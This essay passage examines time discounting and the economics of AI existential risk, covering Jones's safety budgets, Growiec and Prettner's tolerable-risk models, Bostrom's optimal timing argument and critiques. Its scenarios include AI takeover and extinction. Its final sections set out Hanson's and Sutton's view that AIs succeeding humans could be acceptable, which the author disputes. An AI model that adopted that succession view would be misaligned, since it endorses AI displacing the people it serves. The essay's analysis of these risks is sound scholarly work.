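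It is not obvious why later harms should count for less. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek imagine a divorced man who can rescue either his ex-wife or their daughter from a fire. He shares duties towards their children with his ex-wife but not with the daughter. On Lloyd's view, this would favour rescuing his ex-wife, but he should plainly rescue the daughter. Lloyd can avoid this result by counting everything that people could physically influence instead of the duties they actually have, but Beard and Kaczmarek then ask why a mere possibility should create an obligation.

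Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument starts from the fact that causes work only forwards in time. Only people already alive can help us, but people in 2200 can get help from us, from each other and from everyone in between. They compare this to two collapsed mineshafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. A rescuer in A has time to help one trapped miner. Only people in A can help the miners there, while people in either shaft could help the miners in B. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that the rescuer should care more about the miners in A, so that everyone receives a fair share of care.

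The comparison works well for poverty or disease in 2200, which people living then can do something about, but badly for extinction, which would leave nobody to do anything about it. If the danger from AI is twenty years away, only people alive during those twenty years can prevent it. If it is two centuries away, later generations can also work on preventing it, and it seems fair to leave more of the work to them.

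Beard and Kaczmarek think that time preference makes small improvements to the future much less important but only slightly reduces our duty to prevent extinction. They do not calculate this reduction, which depends heavily on the rate of time preference. Even a constant rate of 3% a year removes nearly all the value of later generations, so their conclusion holds only if the rate is very low or falls over time.

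### The rates people reveal in markets

Many economists would rather take the discount rate from people's behaviour than from moral philosophy. The dispute became public with Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, which discounted money at 1.4% a year. Of that, 0.1 percentage points allowed for the chance that an unrelated disaster would wipe out humanity, and the rest allowed for economic growth. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, used 5%. A benefit a century away counts for more than thirty times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

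Nordhaus argued that we can observe the return on investments, and cited figures of around 6% a year. He accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". Arrow et al. (1996) had already named the two methods in *Intertemporal equity, discounting, and economic efficiency*. The prescriptive approach starts from ethics, and the descriptive approach starts from what people do.

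The descriptive approach is most convincing when it compares a project with other uses of the same money. A billion dollars invested at 5% grows to about $131 billion in a century, so a billion-dollar project that gives people in the next century much less than that is a poor way to help them. Greaves accepts this as a way of choosing between investments, but we cannot use it to decide whether to invest the money or spend it on ourselves. The comparison also depends on somebody being there to receive the $131 billion. Leaving people richer could compensate them for a warmer climate, but not for extinction.

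Nordhaus and his allies also appeal to democracy. If citizens' saving and borrowing show that they discount the future at some rate, a government that uses a lower rate seems to overrule them. But people save largely for their own later lives, so we can infer little from this about how much their great-grandchildren should count. The economist Stephen Marglin thought it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Even if he was right, those citizens may care a good deal about whether humanity survives, and interest rates are a poor measure of how much they care.

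Martin Weitzman argued that someone who cannot decide between a low discount rate and a high one should average the discount factors, which are the weights the rates give to a harm at a particular date, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose that 1% and 5% seem equally likely to be correct. Averaging their factors is equivalent to using a rate of 2.8% for a harm ten years away, 1.7% for one a century away and 1.1% for one 500 years away. The rate falls because, over long periods, the 5% possibility contributes almost nothing to the average. Greaves reports broad agreement that something like this is right, though not about why. The British government's 2003 guidance also used falling rates, and recommended 1% for effects more than 200 years away. Uncertainty about the discount rate is therefore a reason to give distant harms more weight than the average rate would.

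### "I shall be dead by then"

A harm ten or twenty years away is a danger to most of the people discussing it. Beard and Kaczmarek put the death rate in 2021 at about 0.8% of the world's population, which suggests that roughly 85% of people alive today will still be alive in twenty years. Many people would give a simpler reason for not worrying, that they will not be around when it happens, but this is usually false for a catastrophe that close.

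People may still feel that a future harm matters less to them because it is not happening yet. Philosophers call this near bias, a preference for having good things sooner and bad things later even when that makes one's life worse overall. For example, someone might put off an hour at the dentist today even though it will mean three hours next year. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults' discount rates averaged about 33% a year. At that rate, a harm ten years away keeps only 6% of its weight.

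Near bias may be no more irrational than many other preferences. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) compares it to supporting the Knicks, a New York basketball team. There may be no good reason to care whether they win, but the preference still counts if we want people to get what they prefer. Part of near bias looks like a mistake, however. Psychologists whom Lloyd cites found that people imagine a future pain as milder than the same pain now, and often think of their future selves much as they think of other people. Someone who puts off the dentist because they wrongly expect the pain to be mild has made an error. And as Marginal Revolution points out, the defence does not extend to later generations, because the people who prefer the benefit now are not the people who will go without it.

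The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus gave a more radical reason for not worrying. He held that everything good or bad for us lies in experience. Death ends experience, and we no longer exist once it comes, so being dead cannot be bad for us. On this view, nothing that happens after our deaths can harm us either.

The usual reply to the Epicurean argument is that death is bad because of what it takes away. A woman who dies at thirty loses decades of life, and this makes her life worse than it would have been, although she never experiences the loss. An Epicurean would answer that there is nobody left to suffer it. Whoever is right, the Epicurean argument doesn't justify discounting later harms. It implies that being killed painlessly tomorrow is no worse for me than being killed painlessly in a century, so the date makes no difference. The argument also concerns only what is bad for the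 person who dies, and people care about others too. Parents, for example, take out life insurance for their children's sake, although they will never see the money themselves.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on later people much more than we notice. He uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. His main example is P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. The infertility doesn't shorten anyone's life, but people lose interest in much of what they used to do. Some have an obvious reason, since a scientist working on a cure that will take fifty years needs there to be patients then, and people who write novels or look after old buildings usually hope that someone will go on enjoying them. Scheffler also observes that everyone now alive will die fairly soon and that nobody treats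 this as a crisis. He concludes that the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival.

Hiller (2023) shows in *Valuing the "Afterlife"* that this last step does not follow. In the novel, the present generation will die and nobody will replace it. The combination is a catastrophe, but that does not tell us which part is worse. Hiller compares it to crossing a desert with apples and oranges but no water. Losing the apples does little harm while the traveller still has the oranges, but then losing the oranges is fatal. This does not show that oranges are worth more than apples, since someone who lost the oranges first could conclude the opposite. Hiller also notes that society in the novel breaks down partly because people selfishly hoard goods when they realise that no younger generation will look after them. The philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that even certain extinction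 would make our lives worthless, and thinks we could still find value in them and live well.

Hiller's criticism defeats Scheffler's ranking, but answering "I shall be dead by then" requires only the weaker claim that many of the things people are doing now would lose some of their point if nobody came after them. That seems true of the scientist, but much less true of someone who mainly enjoys good food and long walks. Such a person could be indifferent to the year 2150 without misunderstanding their own interests, and their reasons to care would have to be moral.

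### Plans that reverse themselves

So far the discount rate has mostly been constant, but in experiments it usually falls as the delay gets longer. Hyperbolic discounting is the standard description of this pattern. In its simplest form, a benefit *t* years away has the weight

*D* = 1 / (1 + *k* × *t*)

where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, the weight falls by half over the first year but by only about 8% between the tenth year and the eleventh.

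Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company expects to finish a powerful AI system in ten years. It can release the system immediately after finishing it, for a benefit of 100, or test it for two more years and release a safer version, for a benefit of 150. The table shows what each plan is worth to the company's managers as the completion date approaches.

| Years until the system is finished | Release at once, hyperbolic | Test first, hyperbolic | Release at once, constant 10% | Test first, constant 10% |
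|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 38.6 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 75.1 | 93.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 124 |

Managers who discount hyperbolically plan sincerely to test the system, but change their minds when it is less than three years away, even though they have learned nothing new about its benefits or dangers. They could have predicted this change, and might reasonably have signed a contract to prevent it. Managers who discount at a constant rate cannot reverse their plans in this way, because the only delay that affects their comparison is the two-year gap between the plans, which never changes.

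But a consistent plan can still be a bad one. At a constant 30% a year, testing first is always worth less than releasing at once, so the managers would choose to skip the tests and never change their minds. Like Parfit, Lloyd objects to constant rates because they eventually make one life today count for more than a billion later ones. He prefers a rate that falls, so that the weight of a later life never drops below some minimum, and he accepts that our priorities will then sometimes reverse. He thinks this minimum might well be below 1/500, low enough, on one set of estimates, to favour malaria prevention over reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology. For the same to hold for AI, on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the minimum would have to be below 1/4,000.

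To show that reversals can be reasonable, Lloyd imagines a man who sets up a charitable foundation and wants it to support a museum because his wife is an archaeologist. He also knows that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher, whose work he will then have more reason to support. His priorities change because his obligations change. The same may be true of whole societies, since Mogensen points out that later generations are different people with different loyalties. The managers don't have this excuse, because they are the same people with the same obligations, and the only change is that the release is closer.

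### Whether the fear of extinction makes people impatient

The economists Growiec and Prettner argue that believing in a high risk of extinction could make people discount the future more. In their model, humanity faces the same chance *M* of extinction in every period, here taken as a year. If humanity survives, each person faces a chance *m* of dying that year, whatever their age. People in the model have no other reason to discount.

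A completely selfish person will enjoy something next year only if humanity and they both survive, so each year of delay multiplies its weight by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). It makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. For someone who cares about their whole family, a later benefit still counts if they die, because their children can enjoy it. If the birth rate is *b*, the yearly factor becomes (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*). In a family of constant size, births balance deaths, so (1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) equals 1 and only 1 − *M* remains. Births cannot make up for the risk of extinction, which would kill the children too.

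Growiec and Prettner also consider what would best serve a person's genes. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so births offset only part of the risk of death. For a constant population, the yearly factor is therefore (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)^(1 − *α*), where *α* is between 0 and 1. The table shows how much weight a benefit keeps after fifty years if *m* is 1% and *α* is 0.5.

| What the person cares about | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Extinction risk of 1% a year |
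|---|---|---|
| Their own life | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Their genes | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Their family | 0.95 | 0.61 |

In each row, the higher risk of extinction removes a little over a third of the weight. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. People who come to expect a catastrophe care less about the long term and invest less in safety, which makes the catastrophe more likely. The one exception Growiec and Prettner allow is that people might still support a measure if they believed it would lower the risk.

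That exception covers most of what matters. The purpose of prevention is to change *M*, but the model treats *M* as fixed and contains no decision about prevention, so Growiec and Prettner have to infer the effect on prevention from the discount factor. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that we should discount only for the background risk, the part that our choice cannot affect, and should count the rest directly as a disadvantage of doing nothing. Otherwise we would be treating the danger from AI as a reason not to remove it.

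Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction can still reduce what prevention achieves. A high risk also favours measures that work quickly. If the risk is 5% a year, a research programme that needs thirty years to produce anything has only about a 21% chance of finishing before humanity dies out.

The paradox also has a problem as an explanation of how people behave now. Growiec and Prettner say that governments act as if the risk of extinction were roughly zero, and a risk that people do not believe in cannot make them impatient. Their other suggestion, that people dismiss dangers that have never happened, fits the present neglect better. The paradox may describe people who already take the danger seriously, but Growiec and Prettner give no evidence that such people become more short-sighted. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has less reason to pay into a pension,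 but no less reason to pay for a measure that would prevent those deaths, and they would need the pension if the measure worked.

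## The case that rests on people already alive

Someone can reject longtermism, discount the future at an ordinary rate and still have good reason to worry about an AI that might kill everyone, because it could kill them and the people they love. This reason holds even on a person-affecting view, which counts only what is good or bad for people who exist or will exist anyway. Its strength depends on the size of the risk, the value we put on a life and what we would give up to take precautions.

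In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say they think longtermism is a poor guide for democratic governments, partly because many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Longtermism would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, has neither problem, and they argue that it still supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

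Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. If such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, as they assume, each person's risk of dying in one is at least five ninths of that 1.85%. They conclude that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for a little over half of that 1%. They admit that the AI estimate is the most speculative of the three and that the worst of the danger may be more than a decade away.

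A harm spread evenly over the next ten years is on average five years away, so a discount rate of 5% a year leaves it with about 78% of its weight. Shulman and Thornley also expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The main difference would be in projects that do little for people alive now, such as refuges to help civilisation recover. They think governments should fund these projects only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.

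### What a safety budget would be worth

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This figure applies to small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. If the danger comes at some point in the next twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, before accounting for how well the spending works. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

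In his model, a person decides how much income to spend on safety over a period of about ten years, at the end of which there is a single chance of extinction. Spending is at the right level when

*u′*(*c*) = −*p′*(*x*) × *D* × *V*

The left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming one dollar less today. On the right, −*p′*(*x*) is the amount by which one more dollar of safety spending *x* reduces the probability of extinction, *V* is the wellbeing in the rest of the person's life, and *D* is the discount factor. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, the condition becomes

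*s* / (1 − *s*) = *e* × *p* × *W*

Here *e* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *W* is the discounted value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, so the calculation doesn't count future generations. For a rough estimate, Jones takes *e* to be at least 0.01 and *p* to be 1%. $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

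The full model assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With a discount rate of 1% a year, Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table changes one assumption at a time. The rows for 3% and 5% come from solving his equation again with the $10 million value of life unchanged.

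| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 13.6% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 11.4% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| One later generation also counts | 29.5% |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% changes the best budget less than halving the risk does. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third, it was nearly always exactly zero. That happens when the risk is very low, for example 0.1% with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, or when safety spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

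### How much the money achieves

These budgets look too large on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. In the model, this spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and the rest of a life is worth about 120 years' consumption after discounting. The reduction is therefore worth only about 0.4 of a year's consumption, roughly a quarter of what it costs. The budgets probably come out too large because the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but doesn't multiply the cost of the spending by the ten years it lasts.

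Counting all ten years has the same effect on the baseline as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget would then be 15.8% for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and zero for a 1% risk or any other risk below about 2.4%. The rough estimate would fall from 1.8% to about 0.18% of GDP a year, which is still around $50 billion for the United States.

The zero comes from a pessimistic assumption about how much risk the first dollars remove. In Jones's baseline, $1 billion removes about one part in 80,000 of the risk. If the risk is 1%, this saves about 40 American lives on average, worth $400 million, which is less than the money spent. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, about 800 times as much. That would save about 34,000 American lives on average, worth $340 billion, or about $210 billion after discounting at 5% for ten years.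 Even if their guess were a hundred times too high, the spending would still pay for itself. The argument from people already alive is therefore strong for spending the first few billion dollars, if good projects exist, and much weaker for spending a tenth of GDP.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also questioned the effectiveness figure, putting two question marks over the 0.01 in his slides responding to Jones, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* He doubted the comparison with Covid too, because people could see who was dying of the disease and what the precautions cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Climate change might be a closer comparison, and he put current US spending on preventing it at about 0.6% to 1.2%. He warned that overconfidence and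 the framing of the questions may have skewed the expert surveys behind the risk figures.

Lashkari also asked whether we can separate spending on safety from building AI more slowly. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect development, so any benefits they delay count against them. Jones's model contains a single decision, but people will learn more about the danger as AI develops and can change course. This could favour waiting for better evidence, provided that it arrives before the catastrophe. Lashkari also suggested that people who don't trust any single probability might choose the policy that does best on the worst plausible estimate. That points towards more spending, because the worst plausible estimates for AI are far above 1%.

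### How much risk would be worth taking

So far I have asked how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. A related question is what chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. The highest chance they should accept, which I'll call the tolerable risk, varies enormously between models.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. They should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth the danger, which happens when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10 (the growth rate divided by the yearly risk). That value is about 6 for an average American today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them.

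How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion, which in these models is the same number as *σ* in the Ramsey rule.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a risk aversion of 1, becoming ten times richer adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people already are, so enormous wealth can justify taking a very large risk. Above 1, there is a limit to the wellbeing that even infinite wealth can provide. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases. The discount rate makes no difference, and neither does whether future generations count, because Jones assumes that the growth and the danger both arrive at once.

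In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026), the economists who argued that a high risk of extinction could make people impatient, spread the benefits out over time, so discounting does matter. Their planner wants the best for humanity and must choose between growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and much faster growth with one. In one of the bad outcomes, a paperclip maximiser kills people immediately. In others, extinction comes later, for example when an AI with too narrow a goal discovers a technology that lets it stop providing something people need to survive. The table shows what the planner would accept in return for growth of 30% a year.

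| Risk aversion | Discount rate | Tolerable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69% | 85 years |
| 1 | 3% | 45% | 42 years |
| 1 | 5% | 34% | 30 years |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.28% | 118 years |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0007% | 1,186 years |
| 2 | 3% | 0.0012% | 379 years |
| 2 | 5% | 0.0013% | 225 years |

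If extinction would come long after the takeover, a higher discount rate makes the planner less cautious. If it would come immediately and risk aversion is 1, a higher rate makes the planner more cautious, because the danger comes before most of the benefits. With a risk aversion of 1.5 or 2, this effect largely disappears or reverses, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway. AI's main benefit is then getting them there sooner, which an impatient planner values more.

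Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, which gives a tolerable risk of 0.28%. The figure is so low mainly because they assume life is already very good. Their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times subsistence, the level at which the model treats life as no better than death. For an average American, that would put subsistence at little more than a dollar a year. Life today would already have 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, and AI could add only the remaining 0.5%. If consumption today were 100 times subsistence instead, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 6%, much closer to Jones's 4%, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction would be 93 years away. Jones bases the value of life on what people pay for safety, and in his model with a risk aversion of 2, life today has about 86% of the greatest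 possible wellbeing.

The level of risk aversion is also disputed. Lashkari cites studies in which the value people put on their lives rises by about 0.5% to 1% when their income rises by 1%. In Jones's framework, that implies a risk aversion of only about 0.3 to 0.8. With risk aversion of 0.7, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 5% or less, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty. The benefits then grow faster than discounting shrinks them, so their total is infinite. This seems a better reason to think the formula breaks down than to accept a 99% chance of extinction.

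Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year makes up an eightfold loss in about seven years, so the planner is in effect agreeing to be seven years behind. They contrast such figures with the roughly $50 million that the world spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. That is a thousandth of the $50 billion a year from the reduced version of Jones's rough estimate.

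Their planner also counts later generations, at a discount. This matters little if the danger is immediate, but the dates depend on it. Everyone alive today will be dead in 196 years, so a person who cared only about existing people would have no objection to an extinction then.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Jones found one important exception to his cautious results. If AI also cures diseases and extends lives, its benefits and its danger can both be measured in years of life, so the ceiling on the value of wealth no longer limits the benefits. People might then reasonably accept large risks.

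Bostrom (2026) bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on this possibility. Like Shulman and Thornley, he considers only people who already exist, but he reaches a very different conclusion. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

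His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that shared our goals could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Suppose that the only choice is between launching it now, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, and never launching it. Launching gives people more years on average if

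(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This result assumes that a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much to me as next year. Let *m* be the yearly chance of death now, 2.5%, and *n* the chance after a successful launch, 0.07%. With a discount rate *r*, the rest of a life is worth 1/(*m* + *r*) years today if there is no launch, and 1/(*n* + *r*) if a launch succeeds. Launching now is better than never launching if (1 − *x*)/(*n* + *r*) is greater than 1/(*m* + *r*), so the tolerable risk is

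(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*)

At a discount rate of 3%, an ordinary life is worth 18 years and the very long one only 33, so the tolerable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom doesn't give the 44% figure, but it follows from the formula in his appendix for the value of launching at any date. That value is (1 − *x*)/(*n* + *r*) for launching today and 1/(*m* + *r*) for never launching.

In this model, discounting the future is a reason for more caution about AI, because the danger comes at the launch and most of the extra life comes centuries later. People usually bring up discounting as a reason to worry less.

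Considering only now or never is also too simple, because people could wait while researchers make the system safer. The last two columns of the table use Bostrom's formula to show how long it would be best to wait if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk every year.

| Discount rate | Tolerable risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
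| 0% | 97% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 1.5% | 61% | 1.7 years | 10.4 years |
| 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | 3.8 years | 12.5 years |

The 97% figure is therefore easy to misread. Even with no discounting, someone who faces a 50% risk and can make the system safer should wait more than nine years, until the risk has fallen to about 19%. People who want to ban superintelligence would consider such waits short. The waits are short because, on these assumptions, 2.5% of the population dies each year of delay.

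Discounting has the opposite effect on the timing if AI would also make life much better. Waiting then postpones the better life, and impatient people dislike that. If life after a successful launch is *q* times as good as life now, a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch whenever

*q* > 1 + (*m* − *n*)/*z*

where *z* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, the reversal happens once life becomes more than about 23% better. If it removes only 1% a year, life has to become about 3.4 times as good. For example, suppose that the risk starts at 20%, safety work removes 10% of it a year, and life would become twice as good. The best wait is about six months with no discounting, but at a rate of 3% it is best to launch immediately. When the choice is between now and never, discounting always lowers the tolerable risk, because there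 is no delay to be impatient about.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion about length of life. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. With his middle estimate of it, the tolerable risk falls only to 93% without discounting, and to about 35% at a discount rate of 3%. The size of the medical benefit matters far more. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the tolerable risk would be 33% without discounting and 15% at 3%.

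In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows down as they run out of easy improvements. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also models safety tests that the system can pass or fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly. This works only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a failed test.

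Reducing the risk is still valuable even if a high risk is tolerable. Without discounting, if a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years of life, reducing the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth 14 years per person. For someone who would otherwise live another 40 years, avoiding a one-point risk of death is worth less than five months. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's premises therefore has more reason than Jones to pay for safety research and less reason to support a long delay.

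### Objections to counting only years of life

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom considers only existing people, even though Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future people. Bostrom says he leaves the impersonal view for later work. Häggström answers that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly if the catastrophe might come before the later work appears.

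This objection is a fair warning about how policymakers might use the paper, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. Häggström's second objection is more damaging. Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, and largely ignores what else they want. Häggström thinks that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but argues that its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people might prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake. That covers only concern for people already alive. Many of them also want humanity to continue after they die, as Scheffler argued, and a person-affecting view gives no reason to ignore what existing people want.

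Häggström's third objection is that nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's own model shows why an average cannot replace consent. At a discount rate of 3%, the tolerable risk is about 76% for someone with ten years left to live and about 34% for someone with sixty. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, and he argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off makes the best date earlier still. But a young person who dies in a failed launch gets nothing from the better odds it offered someone else.

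Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds and other considerations that he thinks are relevant but harder to handle, and he says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. If medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait, and he accepts that a delay of fifty years might then make sense. Nobody has full control over the timing, and a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or become permanent. These are reasons to doubt that a pause would go as planned, whether the tolerable risk is 97% or 1%.

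## The objection that the concern is partiality towards humans

Bostrom, Jones, and Shulman and Thornley disagree about how much risk to accept, but they all measure the danger in human lives. Some critics object to that starting point because they think people who fear a paperclip maximiser are showing partiality, which means giving extra weight to one's own group, in this case humans.

The best-known statement of the objection comes from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk described the conversation, which he dated to 2015, when he testified in his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI in April 2026. In his version, reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and called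 Musk a specieist when Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares quote a fuller account from the New York Times in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that account, Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won. The details are uncertain. Fox Business, in *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, follows a biography of Musk that dates the quarrel to 2013, and we have only second-hand reports of Page's reasons.

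Page's word comes from debates about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer uses "speciesism" to mean ignoring or discounting the interests of sentient creatures merely because they are not human. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, he compares this bias to the ones behind racism and sexism, and proposes giving equal consideration to everyone's interests.

Critics who call fear of AI partial towards humans may be making either of two accusations. The moral charge is that people who fear AI count only human interests, or give them too much weight. The factual charge is that they expect AIs to be worse than future humans without good evidence, which could be true even of someone who cares as much about machines as about people. In the formula for the weight of a concern, the moral charge is an objection to the value given to *L*, the size of the loss, and the factual charge is mostly an objection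 to the value given to *p*, its probability.

### Hanson on descendants who don't share our values

The economist Robin Hanson presses the factual charge. His argument, from 2023, runs roughly as follows.

1. Human cultures can take very different forms, and people's values vary with them.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at a pace that roughly tracks technology and the economy.
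3. Within the next century or so, technology and the economy will probably come to change more than fifty times as fast.
4. Our human descendants will therefore soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours. They will be "unaligned" with us, and more powerful than those of us who are still alive.
5. An unaligned AI differs from these descendants mainly in its material and its origin, and neither should matter much.
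6. So people who accept the prospect of unaligned descendants have no good reason to be far more afraid of unaligned AI.

At fifty times the present pace, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. Parents might find their grown-up children at least as foreign as we would find people from the eleventh century. Hanson allows that the usual story about AI differs in two other ways. Change is very fast, which he finds implausible, and a single AI takes over, which makes humans less likely to keep their property. But he doesn't think people would be safe without AI either. They could hope that their successors would let them retire and live off their investments, but he considers that far from assured.

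In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson adds that AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them for being strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake. This is the weakest part of his case, because an AI carries none of our genes and so descends from us only as a book or a legal system does. What natural selection favours is also a poor guide to what people should want. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a general fear of change.

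### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, defends the successor view, on which it could be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humans if the AIs are worthy of it. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons for thinking that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

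Sutton encourages people to feel good about this. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and the beginning of life, and says we can choose either to call AIs our offspring and be proud of them or to say they are not us and be horrified. He wants to avoid "entitlement", the feeling that things should always go well for humans because we were here first. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he still recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

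Patel accepted all four reasons but pointed out that succession could take many forms. That reply seems right. If succession is inevitable, that lowers *a*, the difference our actions can make, but doesn't make the outcome any less bad. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't make murder a small matter. Patel also doubted that calling AIs part of humanity would settle much, since the Nazis were human and we would not want to hand them the future.

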